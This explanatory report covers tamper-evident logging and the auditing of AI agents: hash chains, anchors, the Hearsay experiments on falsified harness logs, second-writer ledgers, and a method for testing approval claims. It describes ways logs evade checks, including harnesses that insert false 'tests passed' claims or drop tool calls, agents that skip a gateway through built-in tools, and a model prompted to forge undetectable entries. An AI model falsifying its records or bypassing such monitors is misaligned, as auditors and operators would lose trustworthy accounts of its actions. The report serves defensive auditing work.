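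A month later the script turns out to have been faulty, and the correct total was 42,800. An employee changes entry 2 to 42,800, so that the agent appears to have received the right figure and then emailed the wrong one. The hash of entry 2 is now `5b60`, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, `a94b`. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the link between entries 2 and 3 is broken.

The employee could repair the link by putting `5b60` into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, so entry 4 needs a new value too. The employee would then have to recompute the tree, but a program can make all these changes in moments.

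| | Original | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| Entry 2 | `a94b` | `5b60` |
| Entry 3 | `03d8` | `c217` |
| Entry 4 | `e5f2` | `19ad` |
| Merkle root | `f21b` | `90aa` |
| Batch root | `6e09` | `b7d4` |
| Anchor held by the client | `6e09` | `6e09` |

The rewritten log passes every internal check. Only the client's copy of `6e09` reveals that the firm has replaced it.

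Other designers have reached the same conclusion about their own recorders. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recorder for agents on personal computers, and notes that someone with full control of the machine could rebuild the recorder's Merkle tree. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) states that only an external anchor would expose a complete rewrite of the log. A hash chain without an external anchor is therefore weak evidence against the operator, although it can still reveal careless edits or a disk fault.

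### Checking a single entry

The Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without receiving the whole log. For entry 2, the firm provides the record and two hashes, `7c1e` and `48c6`. The auditor hashes the record to get `a94b`, combines it with `7c1e` to get `d3d0`, and combines that with `48c6` to get `f21b`. One more step gives `6e09`, which matches the anchor. If the firm had altered the record, the result would not have matched.

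Each doubling of the batch adds only one hash to this proof. A batch of 100 entries needs 7 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 224 bytes. Zhang measured that size in PunkGo, and 448 bytes for 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

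An auditor of the Flight Recorder who has no access to an entry's contents takes three steps:

1. Hash the record and combine it with the hashes in the proof, then with the previous batch root, to obtain R_t.
2. Compare R_t with the anchor.
3. Check that each anchor's link to the one before it is correct, so that no batch is missing.

This shows that the record existed in this form when the operator anchored it. The auditor can read the tool's name and the time but not, for example, the recipient of an email. To check the contents, the auditor first decrypts the payload with a key from the operator and confirms that its hash matches the one in the record. The auditor then follows the three steps above.

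#### Opening three entries out of a thousand

An investigation may concern three emails in a run of a thousand actions, and the other 997 actions may contain other customers' data. The recorder therefore encrypts each event's payload with a separate key. It derives a key for each batch from one master secret, then derives a key for each event from the batch key. The derivation cannot be reversed, so someone with an event key cannot calculate the batch key or the key to any other event.

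The auditor can use the clear-text details to pick out the three emails and ask for their keys. The operator hands over those three keys, and the other payloads stay encrypted. In a similar scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, a trusted machine gave a reviewer the keys to particular entries, which the reviewer could read but not change.

This protection depends on cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every payload in that batch. But the operator can refuse to provide a key or claim to have lost it. The auditor would then know, for example, that the agent sent an email at a certain time but not what it contained.

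### Cost and detection rates

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mainly on simulated runs of up to 10,000 tool calls, on one computer with an Apple chip. They began with a plain log and added the fields, the hash chain, the Merkle tree and the anchor one at a time to identify the overhead and benefits of each.

With all features on, recording a typical event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The plain log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing the anchor. These delays would hardly matter to an agent that waits seconds for a model to reply. Five real coding runs showed a similar pattern, but they contained only 38 events in total.

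To estimate the cost of anchoring, the researchers sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on the Ethereum blockchain. From the computing work each anchor required, they estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on Base and $6,885 directly on Ethereum. Both figures assume particular fees and an ether price of $2,500, and the researchers call them illustrative.

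An operator can rewrite a batch undetected until its root is public, so smaller batches leave less time for tampering but cost more. At one event per second, batches of 10 would shorten that period to 10 seconds and raise the price to about $23. Batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents and leave the records open to changes for about 17 minutes. The invoice run had only four actions, so it might wait in an unfinished batch for days. If an agent acts rarely, its operator would need to close batches after a set time as well as after a set number of events.

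The researchers then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events in four ways, at ten positions each.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

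The hash chain missed one position in ten, the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught that one too, since the recorder had already stored a hash of every entry in the batch. There were no false alarms.

These rates mostly confirm that the program does what the mathematics predicts, and the deterministic test is little help in estimating how often real tampering would be detected. The first three rows also assume that the culprit changes entries but leaves the stored hashes alone. An operator who wanted to deceive an auditor would recompute all the hashes, as the employee did in the toy log. The fourth row covers that case, in which only the anchor made a difference.

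### Choosing who holds the anchor

A public blockchain is one of several places to put an anchor, and they differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

| Anchor | How it works | Whom or what the auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator or its cloud provider regularly signs a hash of the log | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Write-once storage | The operator saves the log on a medium that nobody can overwrite | Whoever looks after the storage |
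| Timestamping authority | An outside service signs the hash together with the time | The service |
| Transparency log | An outside body adds the hash to a log that it can only extend | That body, unless others check it |
| Public blockchain | A network of computers stores the hash in a shared ledger | The network's continued operation |

Signed digests are already common. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that Amazon's cloud service can produce one every hour. Each digest lists the hash of each log file and includes the signature of the previous digest. An invoice firm that uses this service cannot forge Amazon's signature, so the digests are useful evidence against the firm, though they would be less convincing in a dispute with Amazon.

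Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but never prevent one, so an operator who wants to prevent deletions needs write-once storage, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For an outside audit, someone other than the operator would have to control the storage, because the operator could otherwise replace the disc.

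The best-known transparency logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes how a log's operator can prove that the current log begins with the same entries as an earlier version. In its example, one extra hash is enough to show that a log of seven entries extends an earlier log of four. But the operator might show different versions to different people, so Laurie and colleagues advise treating each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach want auditors to compare the hashes they have received, which would reveal whether the operator had shown them different versions. They also stress that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks the log.

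Similar services for agents are beginning to appear. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a standard in which an independent "evidence custodian" runs the transparency log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder whose creator, Brian Kuan, wants an outside witness to store the number of records and the latest hash. Without a witness, an operator could delete a day of embarrassing records and reseal the log. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project by selling such a service, but the toy log demonstrates the weakness. According to Kuan, the AIUC-1 standard for agents now requires tamper-evident logging.

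#### When a blockchain is useful

Bindschaedler and colleagues say a public blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. They acknowledge that if the parties have agreed on one, a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. The invoice firm and its client already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it. The firm could even email each day's hash to the client. A blockchain makes more sense when an agent deals with many strangers, any of whom might later dispute what it did.

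Even then, the parties need to know whose anchors to look for. The paper's design relies on each recorder publishing its blockchain identity separately, for example in a signed statement. If two anchors under one identity have the same batch number, the earlier one counts. But the recorder has to publish its identity before any dispute, because otherwise the operator could keep two versions of its log under different identities and later present whichever suited it.

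The blockchain also stores only hashes. If the operator loses the payloads and has no other copy, the anchor proves that a log existed but cannot restore it. The researchers did not test their system against any of the alternatives, so their case for a blockchain rests on comparing trust assumptions. For most business agents, a hash held by the customer or an inexpensive timestamping service would probably be enough.

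### What a published hash proves and reveals

An anchored hash proves that data existed by a certain time and has not changed since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) emphasises that the hash does not prove who wrote the data, whether the data is true, or whether the recorder captured the real event. A firm could invent a record on Friday about something that supposedly happened on Tuesday, and the anchor would still verify. A careful auditor would notice the three-day gap, which is a good reason to anchor often.

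The date of a hash has to come from someone other than the party making the claim. Anthropic publishes hashes of reports on software flaws that its models have found but the affected projects have not yet fixed. It can later reveal a report and show that its hash was already on the list. Each entry has a "date committed", but the company says this date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider should therefore date a hash by the earliest independent copy of the list that contains it.

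Anyone with a hash can test guesses about the data, even though the hash doesn't reveal the data directly. Suppose the firm published the hash of the invoice total alone, and a competitor knew the total was a whole number below 100,000. The competitor could hash every possible total in about a second and find the match. Names, phone numbers and yes-or-no approvals are also vulnerable because they have few enough possible values to guess.

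The usual remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the data before hashing it. The firm shares the salt only with the auditor, along with the data. The competitor would then have to guess both the total and the salt, which is impractical if the salt is long enough.

The Flight Recorder publishes only the batch root, which combines many records and would be very hard to guess. Individual records are more exposed because each contains a hash of the unencrypted payload, and the paper does not mention a salt. Someone who received a record without the key could therefore guess a predictable action and check the guess against the hash. The other fields in the payload make this harder, but adding a salt would be a simple improvement. The stream of anchors also gives outsiders a rough idea of how busy the agent is.

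This is also a legal matter in Europe. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, the EDPB generally considers unsalted hashes insufficient to protect personal data and advises keeping the original data and the salt confidential and off the blockchain.

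### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A client might ask the invoice firm to erase an email address from its logs. Deleting the whole entry would break the chain, because the next entry contains its hash. The firm can instead erase the payload and keep the record. In Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway, the operator clears the encrypted contents of old entries, marks them as redacted, and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because the remaining entries contain the same hashes as before. *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft standard for agent logs, replaces deleted data with markers called "tombstones".

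If the hash of the erased data stays in the log, someone could still guess an email address and check it against the hash. The firm should therefore erase the salt along with the data. The hash then still keeps the chain intact, but nobody can use it to test guesses.

The operator can instead destroy an event's encryption key, which also makes backup copies of the encrypted data unreadable. In the Flight Recorder, the operator can recreate that key from the batch key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say it must also destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. By the same reasoning, it must not be able to recreate the batch key from the master secret. Destroying a batch key would also make the other events in the batch unreadable unless the operator had saved their keys separately. Deleting only the event's encrypted payload is simpler if the operator knows where all the copies are.

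Whether any of this satisfies European law is unsettled. PPC Land reports the EDPB's warning that destroying a key protects data only until someone breaks the encryption. The law firm Slaughter and May says in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the regulators missed an opportunity to explain when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim that it is legally sufficient.

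Erasure also creates a risk for auditors because an operator could destroy an inconvenient payload and call it privacy compliance. The surviving record would still show which tool the agent used and when. Crosby and Wallach offer a partial safeguard for routine deletion. In their design, the parties agree on a rule for which entries may be deleted, and the operator can prove that it deleted nothing else. An auditor could also ask the operator to suspend erasure as soon as a dispute begins.

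### Missing actions and compromised recorders

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim to record every action. The recorder protects the events that reach it, but an action that takes another route leaves no record. Kodathala saw this happen when testing a gateway with two agent harnesses. If the harness's built-in tools were left on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. Chained batch roots can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that someone suppressed before the recorder sealed the batch. The Flight Recorder would therefore not record the second email in the invoice example unless both emails had to pass through it.

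The paper suggests, as future work, running the software that handles tool calls inside protected hardware, which could prove to an outsider that the software is a known, unmodified program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though an attacker might steal the hardware's signing key or find a route outside the protected area.

They also accept a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described decades ago. An attacker who controls the computer that writes the log can decide what it writes. Anchors made before the break-in still protect the earlier history. After the break-in, the recorder will chain, seal and anchor false entries just as it does true ones. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a harness's own hash chain flagged none of 28 false or missing entries, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

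## Why a sealed log can still be false: the Hearsay experiments

Dai and colleagues ran that experiment for Hearsay, a study of whether someone who was not present can check the log a harness writes. They posted it in September 2026 and added tests in November. The name comes from the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did. They tried three ways of checking a log: the harness's own hash chain, a careful reader, and a second writer (a system outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions).

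### False entries under a valid hash chain

The researchers tested the hash chain by adding it to aider, an open-source coding agent, and modifying aider to write a false log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced, claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs, and it would still have verified with an outside anchor.

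Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and one of those computed a checksum over it. The other thirteen kept no such log. The study left out Claude Code because its source is not public, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant.

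Claude Sonnet 5 made these judgements, quoting a file and line for each, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. Human reviewers checked a sample of verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33, just below the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers made no claims about those properties. Human reviewers did not check the finding about logs in the same way, although anyone can look up the quoted code.

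Logs can also omit tool calls when nobody has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 logs lacked at least one tool call. Of the 412 calls the model made, 37 were missing from the logs. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument SWE-agent rejects, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

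SWE-agent had refused nearly all of these calls, so the log's gaps are mostly attempts that never ran. An auditor may still need to know about them. If the invoice agent had tried to email a stranger and the harness had refused for some technical reason, a log like this would not show the attempt.

The Hearsay experiments found 33 logs that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses. All but two came from SWE-agent. The number also varied by model, as four of SWE-agent's 28 logs were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5 and twelve were with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator who changes models could therefore start losing log entries without changing the harness.

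### What readers notice

In the main benchmark, five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice per model, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks use small projects with invented data to recreate failures from production systems, such as a "dry run" option that writes to disk. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Of the runs, 140 used Claude Sonnet 5, 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 used GPT-5.5, which was tested on only three of the harnesses.

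Three models then read the logs, one run at a time. Each also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, report whether the log had been altered, and quote evidence for each answer. A program traced every quotation to its author. Thirty-three volunteers repeated parts of the work.

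The table covers the runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5. "Supported" evidence is anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness recorded.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence that was supported | Evidence the reader thought was supported | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
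| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers, by majority | 11 of 14 logs | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The logs clearly helped, since no model named the fault in more than 17% of runs when it had only the final code. The 91% is the majority verdict of three AI graders and may be somewhat high, because the strictest grader gave Claude 72%. Claude was also reading logs of its own runs, but it still named the fault in 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 88% of GPT-5.5's.

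However, all three models overestimated the quality of their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Only 16 to 22% of their quotations came from material the harness had not written, all of it in the two extra files. Those files show what was broken and how the code ended up, but not what happened in between. Similarly, a reader might work out why the invoice total was wrong but be unable to confirm whom the agent emailed.

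To test whether readers notice tampering, the researchers removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 logs. Claude was the best at telling altered logs from clean ones, yet it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught 85% of them but also flagged 42% of the untouched logs. Removed entries were generally harder to notice than added ones. DeepSeek, for example, caught 80% of the additions and 22% of the removals.

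These figures apply to careful tampering. The researchers refined their alterations over five rounds, until Claude could barely tell which of two side-by-side copies had been altered. DeepSeek still did slightly better than chance, so a more skilful forger might fool readers more often.

Readers did no better when aider itself had left out a reply. When asked directly whether a log was a faithful account, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 incomplete logs and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest logs than the incomplete ones. Claude flagged the invented sentence about passing tests all 14 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore ask explicitly whether anything looks false. Newer models may notice more, but no reader can find a missing reply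 if the rest of the log makes sense without it.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

The second writer gives the auditor something to compare the harness's log with. A harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues recorded activity at both points. A proxy (a program through which all traffic to the model passes) stored every request and reply. Another program recorded every process that started, its exit code, and every file that changed. These records form the ledger. It has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest entry.

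A program then compares the two accounts message by message. Anything in the ledger but not in the log is an omission. Anything in the log but not in the ledger is an invented or altered entry. These are the accountant's tests of completeness and occurrence. Here is how they would work on a falsified log of the invoice run:

| Ledger | Harness log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to email the client | The same request | Match |
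| Model asks to email a stranger | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | Model states that it checked the total twice | Invented entry |
| Script output of 48,200 passed to the model | Script output of 42,800 | Altered entry |

Real logs sometimes contain text that the harness wrote itself and never sent to the model, so the program needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for each log format, plus a short list of exemptions. The rest of the system is about 230 lines of code and delays each model call by about a millisecond.

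The comparison found all 28 of aider's false logs. The researchers then tested it on logs with a single altered entry.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original log available | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, each log read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
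| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the most convincing because the researchers committed every rule and exemption before the runs began. The program also reported omissions in 15 of those 84 unaltered logs, but these were genuine because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task, the program flagged every one, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

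The second row shows only one false alarm partly because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the program wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 logs. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, but an auditor working with a new log format should expect similar ones until someone has studied that format.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that contained new text and missed 35 that exploited one gap in the matching rules. After a one-line fix, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round, even though the model knew about the fix. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

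Simply giving the AI readers the ledger helped much less. The share of runs in which they named the fault barely changed, and most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words. Auditors would do better to run the mechanical comparison first, then have people or models examine the differences.

### When the model receives the false result too

A harness could give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The proxy would then record that information as a genuine message, and its record would agree with the log. The Hearsay experiments included such a case, changing the output of failing tests to passing output before it reached the model or the log. The record of processes still exposed all 11 runs in which this happened, because the test program had returned a failure code. It raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

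This works well for tests, which either pass or fail, but the ledger does not independently record what a program printed. If the invoice script crashed and the harness still reported a total of 48,200, the return code would probably reveal the problem. But if the script finished normally and printed 42,800, and the harness changed that figure in both the log and the output shown to the model, nothing in the ledger would contradict the false total.

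There are two other gaps. The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger contains only the return code for it. The comparison also ignores the instructions at the start of a conversation, since the second writer did not see what the user typed. The comparison therefore could not settle a dispute over whether the firm had told the agent to write to the client.

### An operator who controls both writers

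Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest but that the harness may not be. The harness can add to the ledger only under its own name, and in the GPT-5.5 runs it could reach the network only through the proxy. But whoever owns the ledger's database can remove its protections. If the invoice firm ran both systems, it could falsify both accounts, and a match between them would not show that either was true.

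Auditors can check the ledger against the model provider's own copies of the calls. The researchers retrieved the stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. The comparison also gave the same results with the provider's copies. In the later runs on the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, though all of those matched.

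This is strong evidence that the provider's copy can replace half of the ledger, but not the half that covers processes and files, which the provider does not see. In the experiment with false test results, the provider's copy would have contained the same false output. The auditor should obtain the copy directly from the provider, because an operator that fetched it could alter it before handing it over.

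### Missed predictions

The researchers registered their predictions before each experiment and published the ones that failed. Of the 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held as written. Several of the failed predictions were about the comparison program. It found 8 of 10 invented entries on one of the last two harnesses and 5 of 7 altered entries on the other, below the predicted 85% and 90%. The researchers did not repair the rules, because changing them after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of the test. Across all five harnesses whose rules were fixed beforehand, the program found 116 of 122 alterations (95%), which is a fairer summary than 64 of 66.

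A prediction about omissions on opencode also failed. The registered scoring script found only 3 of the 8 omissions because it could not properly read a text export of opencode's database. After the researchers decoded the export, the same comparison found all 8. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result.

The researchers had also expected at least half of the agents that received false test results to leave the fault unfixed, but only 2 of 14 did. This is reassuring about the agents, but it also means that a successful fix is poor evidence that the log is accurate.

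### From coding to emails and payments

Coding is unusually easy for a second writer to record. The tasks needed no internet access, so the researchers could block every connection except the one to the model, and almost everything the agents did was a process or a file change on one computer. The invoice agent has to reach a mail server, so its second writer would need to record that connection too, and even then would capture only what left the firm's computer.

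*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) explains why this is a problem when agents send messages, charge cards or place orders. After a crash, a timeout or a lost confirmation, the software that called an outside service may have only partial evidence of whether the action happened. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a service creates a support ticket, but the agent's software fails before saving the result. The log then contains a request with no outcome, and a ledger on the same computer might be no more complete. Only the outside service could confirm that the ticket exists.

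At seven minutes, the runs were also much shorter than the hours or days that agents now work. None of the tasks involved several agents working together. Longer runs would probably not weaken the basic comparison, since each message either has a match or does not, but they would produce more false alarms to investigate and more chances for an action to bypass the second writer.

### Who could be the second writer

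An operator could install a recorder in the operating system, below the harness. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes one that reads traffic to the model at the point of encryption, records system actions such as opening files and starting programs, and gives related events the same number. The recorder requires no changes to the agent, and its design can be adapted to products such as Claude Code. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead proposes placing recorders around the agent's tools and using a separate program to score how well the agent's account matches the records. In its example, an agent reported searching in Montreal when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

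Both designs would help an operator that wants to know what its own agents did. They are weaker in a dispute with the operator, because the operator installs the recorder and owns the computer. An outside company could run the recorder or receive its entries as they appear, much like the "evidence custodian" in Emirdag's proposal. The operator could then no longer secretly change entries the recorder had already sent, though it could still run an agent on another computer without telling anyone.

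Log files written by the same program are not independent records of what happened. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, notes that tool calls that appear in the agent's log files but not in the session transcript can suggest tampering. Comparing the two is worthwhile because a careless person may edit only one of them. But OpenClaw writes both, so a fault in the program could affect them equally.

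The model provider is the most obvious outsider to keep a copy because it already handles every call, but its copy is becoming less dependable as evidence. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's softened retention rule puts the data in cloud storage that only the customer controls. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero retention with its new safety monitoring to provide their own storage. Both arrangements put the outside copy back under the operator's control. If the provider kept a salted hash of each message, that might preserve much of the copy's value as evidence without storing the text, though neither company appears to offer this.

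Providers also have their own interests. In a dispute over whether the model or the harness caused the harm, the provider is a party. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has no provider to ask.

Whoever does the work, the auditor should describe the arrangement precisely. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that no record be labeled "verified" without also stating who checked it, what evidence they used and how separate they were from the agent. A client would then know whether the firm's own IT department had kept the second log.

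### The privacy cost of a second copy

The ledger in Hearsay needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, but the way the researchers stored it, it took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs. Storing a ledger of that size is cheap, but it can expose sensitive data. A proxy that stores every message to the model also stores every customer file, password or medical detail that the agent reads. The invoice firm's ledger would contain all of its March invoices, even though the dispute concerns a single email.

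Having an outside second writer keep a copy of a firm's data also gives litigants and hackers another place to look for it. During The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations and business data that it would normally have erased within 30 days. The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

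*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a logging system should have rules for access, retention and redaction from the start, or it becomes an unlimited surveillance record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests showing each group different information. An auditor would see the agent's permissions and its software versions, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reason for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

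These rules conflict somewhat with the comparison, which can find omissions only if the second writer recorded everything. A firm that deleted sensitive messages from the ledger early would also delete the evidence that its log was complete. One compromise would be to compare the two copies soon after each run, while both exist, and keep the full text only where they disagree. The auditor would then have to trust whoever ran the comparison, so the firm should not do it alone.

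## Checking one claim against three logs: the email agent

Comparing two logs gives an auditor a list of differences, but whether any of them matters depends on what the operator claimed. In Zhao's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The agent reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them to people outside the firm. Zhao ran no agent and invented the records to teach the method, so the example provides no measurements.

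### Rewriting the claim

Nobody can check the firm's statement as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or which records could prove it wrong. For example, approving twenty emails with one click might or might not count. If the firm and the auditor settle such points only after reading the logs, the firm can argue for whichever interpretation fits the logs.

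Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict and the auditor can obtain the records it names.

| Element | In the email case |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment to an outside address must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
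| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

A grant is a permission issued by the authorization server, which is separate from the agent. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, a server that computes the hash of each attachment it delivers.

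The new claim is narrower than the old one. It covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential contract into the body of a message without breaching P-7. It also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. A customer who read only the original sentence would probably expect more protection. Zhao advises operators to write each claim in the full form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet with it.

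The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took at least one action within the claim's scope that violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
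- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor must then name the missing record.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao gives the auditor different evidence in each of five situations, labelled A to E. The person whose approval is in question has the account name `user:alvarez`.

| State | Agent's log | Grant log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | – | – | – | Claim undecidable |
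| B: `tx-19` | Names grant `g-5531` | Alvarez approved `g-5531` for this recipient and file | Delivery to that recipient; same file | Email complied |
| C: `tx-23` | A confirmation in the chat interface; no grant | No matching grant | Delivery to a press address; same file | Email violated P-7; claim contradicted |
| D: `tx-31` | No grant or correlation identifier | Lost for that hour | Not specified | Email undecidable |
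| E: a fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Email undecidable |

In state A the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can usefully report that the permissions are too broad, but cannot tell from the settings what the agent sent in March.

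The three logs are consistent for `tx-19`. The server recorded Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash as the grant. This email complied with P-7. The claim as a whole still lacks support because it also covers every other attachment the agent emailed that month.

The agent sent `tx-23` two days later. Its log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the agent's own chat interface wrote that entry, and the authorization server has no grant for the email. P-7 requires a grant, so the email violated the policy and the claim is contradicted. Alvarez may well have clicked the button, and the verdict does not establish that Alvarez was unaware of the email or did not want to send it.

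This finding depends on a complete grant log. Because P-7 allows approval in advance, the log must cover the whole period in which someone could have approved the email. If the server had lost an hour of records from the previous day, a grant for `tx-23` might have been among them, and the auditor could no longer call the email a violation.

That problem arises with `tx-31`. The firm lost the relevant hour of the grant log when it moved its data to new storage. The agent's entry also lacks a correlation identifier, a code that lets an auditor match entries for the same email across logs. A grant may have existed, so Zhao considers it an error to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

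An "undecidable" verdict is fair to a firm that lost the log by accident, but it could reward one that lost it on purpose, since it sounds better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. One answer would be to extend Brundage and colleagues' advice on refused access and let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a firm cannot explain the loss.

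In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have sent it, because people share the agent's account. The missing grant would matter only if the agent sent the email, and confirming that would require the gateway to record which program connected to it.

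### Why one email can refute the claim

Because the claim covers every email, it is easier to refute than to support. One email that the agent definitely sent is enough to contradict it if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for that email, however many other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every delivery to a grant and show that the gateway logged every delivery. If the agent sent 400 emails and the auditor matched 399, but the grant record for the last one was lost, the claim would remain undecidable.

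Operators can remove some of these obstacles by changing what they record. In Zhao's case, adding a correlation identifier to every email and having the gateway record the sending program would remove two of them. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering anything, which would have stopped `tx-23` from leaving the firm.

### The proof that the agent's log is not enough

Zhao proves that some kinds of evidence can never support such a claim, however skilled the auditor. The proofs rest on a simple model:

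- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit an action from its log but never logs an action it did not take.
- Independent writers, here the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.
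- A complete log contains every event of its kind for its period.

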